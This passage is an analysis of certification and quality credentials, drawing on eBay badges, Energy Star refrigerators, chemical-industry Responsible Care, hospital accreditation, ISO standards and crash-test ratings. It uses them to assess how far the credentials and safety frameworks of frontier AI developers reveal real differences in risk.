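A stricter badge isn't always better. It leaves more mid-range sellers without a badge, so customers think less badly of unbadged sellers, and the model predicts that more very poor sellers will enter as a result. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Xiang Hui gives the example of ride-hailing, where nobody needs a superstar driver and the platform mainly wants to remove the terrible ones. In such cases, he says, "you might actually want to lower the bar". Someone whose main fear is one reckless AI developer would similarly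 want a bar that the weakest developer can and will reach, with a serious penalty for missing it.

### Stopping at the line

eBay changed its badge again in February 2016, five months after announcing the new criteria. *Designing Quality Certificates* reports that among sellers close to the new thresholds when eBay announced them, those just below improved much more than those just above. This uneven improvement produces bunching at the thresholds.

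How tightly firms bunch above the bar depends on how precisely they can predict their scores. Suppose the inspector's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A kitchen that wants a 95% chance of getting the sticker has to aim for about 75, five points above the bar. If the error falls to 1 point, aiming for 72 is enough. More accurate measurement therefore lets firms aim closer to the bar. But it can also encourage effort, because firms that had thought the result was mostly luck now know that work will improve their chances. *Designing Quality Certificates* finds that the eBay redesign had both effects, and that overall, sellers got better at the things the new badge counted.

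The clearest example of bunching comes from American refrigerators. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examines the full-size models on sale between 2003 and 2011. Federal law limits how much electricity each type of refrigerator may use, and the Energy Star label goes to models that use at least a set percentage less. That percentage was 10% until January 2004, 15% until April 2008 and 20% after that.

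Most models were either just within the federal limit or exactly at the Energy Star line. Few went beyond the line unless the government had announced a new one. The cluster at the line followed changes in the requirement. Manufacturers launched models that met a new requirement in the same year the government announced it, and once it took effect they dropped models that had lost the label. As in the three-developer example, manufacturers either make the effort to reach the bar or do as little as they can, though here the minimum is the legal limit rather than zero.

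Houde has no comparison group of refrigerators without an Energy Star label, so other causes are possible, but they are unlikely to have produced a cluster at each new line. A more serious doubt is that manufacturers supplied the electricity figures. Some of the bunching could come from inaccurate reporting rather than the refrigerators' actual electricity use, as it did with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

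Refrigerators with the label sold for only 1% to 6% more, which agrees with Houde's earlier estimate that shoppers would pay between $16 and $75 extra for it. That small premium was enough to reorganize the whole market around the label's cutoff. For most of the programme's history, getting the label cost a manufacturer almost nothing beyond building the product, because it already had to measure the electricity use for other purposes.

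Shoppers could have compared estimated running costs on the compulsory EnergyGuide label. Houde found that some did and ignored the star, some relied on the star and ignored the running costs, and many paid no attention to either. If enough shoppers look only at the star, a manufacturer gains little by going beyond what it requires. The same problem can arise when a safety minimum is combined with published scores above it. In the example, the strongest developer went on to 1.4 because customers read the scores. If hospitals check only whether a supplier has passed, the developer will stop at 1.2 and the published scores will make no difference to effort.

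A bar can also go out of date. Suppose new techniques make safety half as expensive for all three developers, which doubles their abilities to 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8. If the pass/fail bar stays at 1.2, they all stay at 1.2 and keep the savings. If the certificate instead reports exact levels above a minimum of 1.2, the mean safety level rises to 2.0 without a rule change. If more capable models make safety twice as expensive, only the strongest developer still meets the old bar, and the other two stop trying to meet it. A regulator that relies on a pass/fail certificate therefore has to keep adjusting the bar, and needs to know roughly what safety costs the weakest developer it wants to keep in the scheme.

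The Energy Star line for refrigerators rose twice in the years Houde studied, and manufacturers had a year's notice each time. They kept up so easily that some could probably have built more efficient refrigerators sooner. Houde mentions that they may have held back on purpose to avoid encouraging the government to set a stricter requirement. AI developers could reason the same way. There are only six of them, so each one's results would weigh heavily in any decision about the next line, and a developer that did much better than it had to would give the regulator a reason to ask for more.

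## What happened in industries where nearly every firm was certified

The Energy Star label depends on a result, the electricity a refrigerator uses. Most audits planned for AI developers will check procedures instead. American chemical companies and hospitals have held credentials of that kind for decades, and researchers have compared the credentials with later pollution, accidents and deaths. Car safety ratings provide a contrast because they are based on crash tests.

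### A code that bound every member

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of chemical companies sank during that decade, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made a common code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Most chemical companies weren't members, however. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) counted 130 participants in 1990 and 160 in 1996, among about 1,500 firms. The participants were mostly large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

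The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of pollution or safety that a firm had to reach. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Since nobody outside the company checked anything, membership wasn't yet a certificate in the sense used for AI developers.

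King and Lenox used the emissions data that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Companies that scored badly were more likely to be members, so membership in 1990 was a sign of somewhat higher pollution, much as TRUSTe's privacy seal was a sign of a less trustworthy website. Members also improved more slowly than other firms over the next six years, but this finding is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, though that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The whole industry's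 toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so a member could truthfully report large progress while doing no better than competitors outside the scheme.

King and Lenox argue that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. If King and Lenox are right, a shared credential can remove that information, because a careless company and a careful one both point to the same programme.

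### More pollution and fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join a trade association, so it is hard to separate the effect of the association's code from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains part of the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow plant there, Dow has more reason to join the association, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a participant for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Researchers can use plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of participation, as long as Dow doesn't respond to the pressure by installing the same new equipment at both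 plants.

By this method, participating in the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Emissions at the average plant were falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of reductions.

The same two economists then studied accidents and found the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a drop of 69%. An accident had to kill somebody or put at least three people in hospital to count, according to the slides for their *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The size of the benefit is uncertain. When they simply matched participating plants with similar ones outside the scheme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, less than a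 quarter as large.

Both findings can be true, because the harm falls on different people. An explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant, so a company that learns a safer procedure from other members has a strong reason to use it. Pollution within the legal limits mostly harms the neighbours. A company cuts it partly because campaigners and regulators are watching, and membership may have persuaded them to watch less closely. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits King and Lenox's account of a code that both helps members share good practice and shields poor performers.

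Members benefited from Responsible Care because it protected the industry's shared reputation, whether or not it cleaned up their plants. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began.

### Outside auditors arrive

Critics had doubted from the start that members kept their promises. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group phoned 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Just over half responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, a quarter of the plants were willing and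 able to share the information.

In 2002 the association approved a certificate that required independent audits. From 2005, auditors had to certify each member's management system, first at headquarters and a sample of plants by the end of 2007, and again every three years. Quality Digest reports that members also had to submit performance data, which the association would post for each company on its website. Andrew King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

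The measured results mostly fell short of that promise. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the scheme, before and after the change, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no discernible effect.

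| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Members and non-members, 1987–1996 | Members dirtier at the start; no sign that they improved faster |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution inside and outside the scheme, 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher inside |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents inside and outside the scheme, 1988–2001 | Fewer inside, by 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year |
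| Vidovic and colleagues | Pollution before and after outside certification, 1996–2010 | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents before and after outside certification, 1996–2010 | No significant effect |

The last two rows are consistent with the third because they cover whether outside audits added anything for companies already in the scheme. The answer could be no even if joining had once made plants safer. Li and colleagues (2014) also reran the accident comparison for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit from membership in those years. Either the gains came early, or other companies caught up. The law also came to require more of what the code covered, which left certification less to change. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

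The result may have been disappointing because auditors certified the management system, and a company can have an orderly system for managing emissions while emitting as much as before. This explanation is likelier than the more hopeful one in the 2014 paper, that outside certification works where a scheme has been failing, as with pollution, and is redundant where it has been succeeding. The 2014 paper relied on a preliminary finding, absent from the 2019 article, that members' emissions had fallen after 2005.

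The association's own figures are much more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) describes its members as three times as safe as the chemical business in general, and its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious class of process accidents since 2017. The first figure doesn't separate the effect of the code from the effect of which companies join, the problem the economists spent most of their effort on. The second figure has no comparison group.

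### Accredited hospitals and the rest

Medicare, a federal insurance programme, pays most older Americans' hospital bills. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital needs either accreditation from an approved private body or a satisfactory review by state inspectors. About three-quarters of hospitals pay for accreditation, and one accreditor, the Joint Commission, has over 80% of the business.

Private and state inspectors both look mainly at whether a hospital has the staff, facilities and policies that good care requires, and pay less attention to whether patients recover. The Joint Commission arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months, and state inspectors are supposed to come every year.

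*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed only by their state. The study covered 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over, 96% of them to accredited hospitals. State-reviewed hospitals were more often small and rural, so the researchers adjusted for size, location, teaching status and how ill the patients were, and compared hospitals within the same region.

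| Outcome | Accredited | State review only |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the readmission gap for medical patients and the difference in patients' ratings, which favoured the state-reviewed hospitals, were statistically significant. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation wasn't associated with lower mortality, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The gap in deaths among medical patients was 0.4 percentage points, or one death for every 250 patients, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.8 points. It wasn't statistically significant because the researchers had set a stricter threshold than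 usual to account for making four main comparisons. A small benefit for medical patients remains quite possible. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, was still disappointed, telling the Wall Street Journal that "it really makes you worry" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018).

The comparison is close to what a patient choosing between two hospitals needs, and it suggests that accreditation is a poor guide. But it can't show whether inspections save lives, because every hospital in the study had to satisfy one of two sets of inspectors. The results would look the same if both kinds of inspection worked equally well or if neither did anything. An American health agency's summary of Lam and colleagues suggests that the two kinds have converged in methods and effectiveness. The study also can't show how bad the worst hospitals would be without inspections, since that would require a comparison with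 hospitals that nobody inspects.

Defenders of accreditation point to a larger literature. Pellegrini (2019) cites a count of 170 published statistical studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. He argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. But a count weights weak and strong studies equally, and Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on hospitals examined procedures that the Joint Commission emphasises and inspects. We would expect hospitals to do well on those procedures.

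A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. Some of the studies compared hospitals by how fully they complied with an accreditor's standards, and patients were less likely to die in the hospitals that complied more fully. So an accreditor's detailed findings can contain useful information about risk that accreditation alone doesn't provide.

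The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by a newer competitor, DNV. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure (11.1% for the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% for DNV's). At the usual significance threshold, about one difference in 24 comparisons would appear by chance. But *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, an earlier study using 2018 data, also found a difference between the two in heart-failure deaths, so this one may be real. Kayfes excluded small hospitals but didn't adjust for other differences between the groups.

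Hospitals may also behave differently during inspections. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, and found that a slightly smaller share of the inspection-week patients died. If hospitals become more vigilant for a week and then relax, an inspection can make patients safer but reveal little about how the hospital normally performs.

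In January 2026 the Joint Commission cut its standards from 1,551 to 774, according to Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* (2025), and put them online for anyone to read. According to the National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*, an affiliate of the Commission is adding separate certifications based on patients' outcomes. Arnett reports that inspectors will carry out their visits as before. It is too early to know how these changes will affect patients.

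### Certified procedures that stay on paper

DNV requires the hospitals it accredits to follow ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality. A related standard, ISO 14001, covers environmental management, and chemical companies can use a version of it to satisfy Responsible Care. Over a million organisations worldwide are certified to one or the other. Auditors check that an organisation has set itself goals, written procedures for reaching them and kept records of whether it follows them, but neither standard sets a minimum level of quality or a limit on pollution.

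An organisation can pass such an audit and then ignore the procedures. Staff update the manuals and fill in missing records before the auditor comes, then go back to working as they always have. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, surveyed American plants certified to ISO 14001 on how far the standard had become part of daily work, and compared the answers with the plants' pollution. The plants varied a good deal in how seriously they took the standard, and those that put it into practice had better environmental records.

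Suppose that half of the certified plants follow their procedures and cut pollution by 10%, while the other half do nothing. Certified plants then cut pollution by 5% on average, and a researcher could fairly report that the certificate works. But someone living next to one of these plants could not tell from its certificate whether that plant had cut pollution at all.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, found more favourable results for ISO 9001, a standard that critics dismiss as paperwork. They matched Californian companies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

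The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Levine and Toffel measured averages across adopters, which can be good even if many adopters follow the standard only superficially. They also couldn't match companies on every characteristic. A well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive, in which case the certificate is informative about the company without having improved it. Their results were weakest on safety, which is what an AI certificate would be for.

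Research on ISO 14001 suggests the same. A 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues reviews this research and highlights two studies that compared certified and uncertified plants over time. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more. Another study found lower emissions among early adopters. That would make sense if the companies keenest to cut pollution seek certificates first and others follow because their customers insist. Once every company is certified, the certified group includes all the reluctant ones.

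### Crash-test stars

Since the 1979 models, the US government has crashed new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and published the results. In 1993 it began to convert the results into star ratings. Five stars in the frontal test meant that the occupant had at most a 10% chance of serious injury in a similar crash, and four stars meant at most 20%. Government contractors bought the cars, and the ratings were based on the forces that dummies recorded, not on procedures or paperwork.

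By the mid-2000s, nearly every model had four or five stars. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2005 that the ratings gave buyers little help in comparing cars and manufacturers little reason to improve them. A buyer who knew that every model had at least four stars could tell that none exceeded a 20% risk in this particular crash, but had almost no basis for choosing between them.

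Ratings crowded at the top partly because cars had become safer. In a 1994 report, Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency that runs the tests, compared early test results with real head-on collisions between two cars. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of the one with the better test result was 20% to 25% less likely to be killed. As test results improved between the 1979 and 1991 models, the death rate of belted drivers in head-on crashes fell by a similar proportion. Seat belts, airbags and other rules were also changing, so the tests can't be credited with all of that decline.

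The government made the programme's tests harder for 2011 models. It added a side-on crash into a pole, put a dummy the size of a small woman in some of the seats and combined the results into a single overall rating. Of the first 30 or so models it tested, only two, a BMW and a Hyundai, got five stars overall, and a small Nissan got two. The cars were no more dangerous than the previous year's, but the harder tests revealed differences between them that the old ratings had not shown.

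Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, started in 1997 and has raised its requirements repeatedly. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, but the ageing design got no stars when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. Each rating carries the year of the test because five stars required more in 2017 than in 2005.

Euro NCAP star ratings also predict injuries on the road. *Comparison between Euro NCAP test results and real-world crash data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) used Swedish police reports of two-car collisions. It found that the risk of fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of plus or minus 32 percentage points. For all injuries, including minor ones, the risk was only 10% lower. The ratings were best at predicting the outcomes they were designed around. But once two-star cars are no longer sold, this comparison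 doesn't help buyers choose between the cars that remain.

Star ratings are a limited measure of safety even when they vary between cars. A frontal rating comes from crashing the car into a fixed wall, so it can't be used to compare a small car with a heavy one, which will usually protect its occupants better if the two collide. It also doesn't measure how likely the car is to crash.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

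| | Firms | How often harm shows up | How fast the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 130–160 members among about 1,500 | Emissions every year; a few serious accidents per 100 plants | Slowly |
| Hospital accreditation | 4,400 hospitals | Constantly; about one in ten medical patients in the study died within 30 days | Slowly |
| Crash-test stars | Dozens of makers, hundreds of models | Tens of thousands of US road deaths a year | A new design every several years |
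| Frontier AI | Six in the White House accord | Serious incidents are rare so far | New models every few months |

Responsible Care is the nearest parallel to the White House accord. Both began as voluntary promises by large companies under public pressure, and in both the companies set their own targets. AI developers also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, since a disaster at one would lead regulators to act against the rest. The accord calls for an outside auditor from the start, which the chemical industry took 16 years to require. But outside auditors made no measurable difference in that industry, so the requirement offers only limited reassurance.

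A smaller industry did better. American nuclear operators formed their own safety body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with reducing the risk of accidents. The operators were few and barely competed, and a government regulator backed the scheme. Twice the industry body passed findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and the accord doesn't give a regulator that role.

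Hospitals show what to expect from an audit of procedures when the alternative is another such audit. But hospital results are available quickly and the government publishes them, so patients don't have to rely on the certificate. AI customers have no comparable figures. AI developers also have no equivalent of the head-on car collision, which is common and well recorded enough for someone to check whether a crash test measures the right thing.

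Car safety ratings are the most encouraging example, but also the hardest to copy quickly. The US government took almost two decades to move from its first star ratings to the tougher tests. An AI test left unrevised for that long would be used to grade systems its designers did not anticipate.

It will also be much harder to find out whether AI certificates work. Most chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care, so economists could compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that in more concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join at once, which makes the effect of joining difficult to identify. All six signatories of the accord are due to hire auditors by the same date.

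This problem is worse when harm is rare. Take the six developers in the running example, whose yearly risks of a serious incident range from 0.5% to 8%, and suppose that a certificate cut each risk by 69%, the larger estimate for chemical accidents. The chance that all six would go ten years without an incident would be 52% with the certificate and 11% without it. Ten years without an incident would therefore raise the odds that the certificate had this effect, rather than none, less than fivefold, and by then the developers would be selling quite different systems.

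## How AI developers with the same credentials differ

The auditors promised under the White House accord have yet to report, so nobody can compare developers by their audits. But the developers already share several older credentials, and researchers have scored the practices behind some of them. Five credentials are worth comparing:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside body audits the company and awards a certificate.
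- **The EU code** is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.
- **The Seoul commitments** date from a summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework. Four more joined later.
- **A frontier safety framework** is a company's own document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them.
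- **The Paris Call** of November 2026 commits developers to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down their models, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The table covers the five accord signatories best known for their models, plus the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu.

| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code | Seoul commitments | Published framework | Paris Call |
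|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Not verified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not verified | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Not verified | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Not verified | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not verified | No | Yes | No | No |
| **How full** | At least one | Four, and one in part | Full | Full for the American five | Three |

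A company marked "Not verified" may still hold the certificate. The EU column follows the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. The next two columns draw on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluator METR, and on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Governments published different lists of who had joined the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that others may still join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding three governments and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The lists agree on all seven developers in the table.

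Every developer in the table has joined the Seoul commitments, so joining doesn't distinguish one from another. It also shows hardly anything about the minimum standard they meet, because a company could join by making a promise, and neither Mistral nor Z.ai has published the framework it promised. All the American developers in the table have published a framework, but California's SB 53 requires this of large frontier developers, so having one is no longer a sign of unusual care.

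Developers differ in whether they signed the EU code and the Paris Call, but those differences don't necessarily reflect risk. Meta rejected the EU code, saying it restricts innovation, but must still comply with the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Mistral signed the EU code, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but came last of nine companies in the AI Safety Index.

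### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Of the five credentials, only ISO/IEC 42001 is a certificate in the strict sense. Like ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, it covers a management system, here the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to govern its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard as requirements for setting up, running and continually improving such a system.

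The process has four main steps:

1. The company writes a scope statement, which says which systems or parts of the business the certificate will cover.
2. It assesses the risks and chooses from the standard's list of 38 controls. According to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by a company that sells AI voice agents, these cover matters such as who is accountable, what data the systems use, how the company assesses their effects, and how it deals with suppliers.
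3. An auditor reads the documents and looks for evidence that staff follow them.
4. The certification body issues a certificate for the stated scope.

The certificate comes from a process audit, and the standard lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers both require a named executive to approve a risk assessment before each release. One tests its model for two months and won't release it if the yearly risk of a serious incident is above 1%. The other tests for two days and accepts a risk of up to 10%. If each follows its own procedure and keeps good records, both can hold the certificate. The certificate doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how often it causes harm.

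Customers can also overlook a certificate's scope, and coverage can vary between one company's products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists six of eight business products as covered by all three security and privacy audit programmes on the page, and the other two as covered by only two. The page doesn't list the consumer version of ChatGPT. In a footnote to its ISO/IEC 42001 announcement, the business-software company ServiceNow says the certificate covers only one named management system.

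Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "independent validation" that it had a framework for identifying and reducing risks. That description is fair as long as readers understand that the auditors validated the framework, not the safety of the models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has the same certificate. StackPosture, a small website that tracks companies' credentials, recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI's trust portal listed ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's own product page, updated in late July, doesn't list it. Both could be right, since a page organised by product might leave out a certificate for the company's management system.

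### Scores for the 2023 White House pledges

AI companies had made promises to the White House before the 2026 accord. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined a year later. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

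The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI was not part of the 2023 group.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

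A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, and it may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

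Some points were also easy to earn. The average score for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, since all had joined the same government-run consortium. Only seven got the next point, for belonging to one that shares information about risks.

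The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group was already closer to what the pledges required.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader and more recent comparison called the AI Safety Index. It comes out twice a year, and the fourth edition appeared in July 2026.

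The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six subjects: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. They use company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades, which range from an F, worth 0 points, to an A+, worth 4.3. Not every expert grades every subject. The institute averages the experts' grades for each subject, then averages the six subject scores.

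| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
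| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+.

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade, one got a higher grade and three stayed the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes in the Index. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI did not answer the survey, so the experts had less evidence about it.

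But companies control much of the evidence. The institute can't check their claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributed the gap between the top three companies and the rest in the previous edition partly to limited disclosure. In the July edition, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may also be more open, but answering questions also gives the experts more to credit a company for.

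A few indicators reward openness or opinions more directly. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. They also get credit for signing the EU code and keeping the Seoul commitments, so the Index partly counts the credentials in the first table again. All of these indicators fall under information sharing. Averaging only the letter grades for the other five subjects puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai and leaves the rest of the order unchanged, but those grades still depend on what companies disclose.

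The scores are also uncertain because they depend on expert judgement. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little. If four experts graded a subject and one of them raised a grade by one step, such as from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.013, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But the same change would barely narrow the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

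### What the safety frameworks have in common

A published framework is the credential closest to what auditors will check, since several planned schemes involve testing whether a company follows its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the available frameworks. It counts 12 companies that had published one, although 20 had signed the Seoul commitments. The frameworks set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and keep them secure, what safeguards it will apply when it releases them, and who is accountable. METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its contents.

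Each company writes its own thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which it promises to act. Two companies could both promise extra safeguards once a model can "substantially assist" someone making a biological weapon. One might mean help that is useful to a novice, and the other might mean help that is available nowhere else. A model could easily pass the first threshold without reaching the second. The first company would then have to add safeguards, while the second could release a similar model without them and still follow its framework.

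The experts who graded the Index found that many thresholds lacked numbers, and that frameworks differed in what happens when a model reaches one:

| Company | Grade for framework | Main weakness or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Replace thresholds described in words with measurable ones |
| OpenAI | C+ | Company leaders can override the internal safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement |
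| Meta | C- | Needs a way to audit whether it follows the framework |
| xAI | D | Reaching a threshold doesn't trigger any set decision about release |

The first table lists all five companies as having a framework, but their grades range from B- to D, a difference of 1.7 points. Z.ai, which has no published framework, got a D-, only 0.3 points below xAI's D. The institute notes that Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the experts' grades differed much more among the five companies with frameworks than between xAI and Z.ai.

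A developer can also weaken its framework and keep the same credential. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came too close to a danger level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A table of which developers have a framework would have shown "Yes" for all four both before and after the change.

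In the planned audits, an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework could pass a company that has just made its framework easier to comply with.

### Disclosure, practice and risk

Two developers with different scores may differ in what they disclose, what they do, or how likely they are to cause harm.

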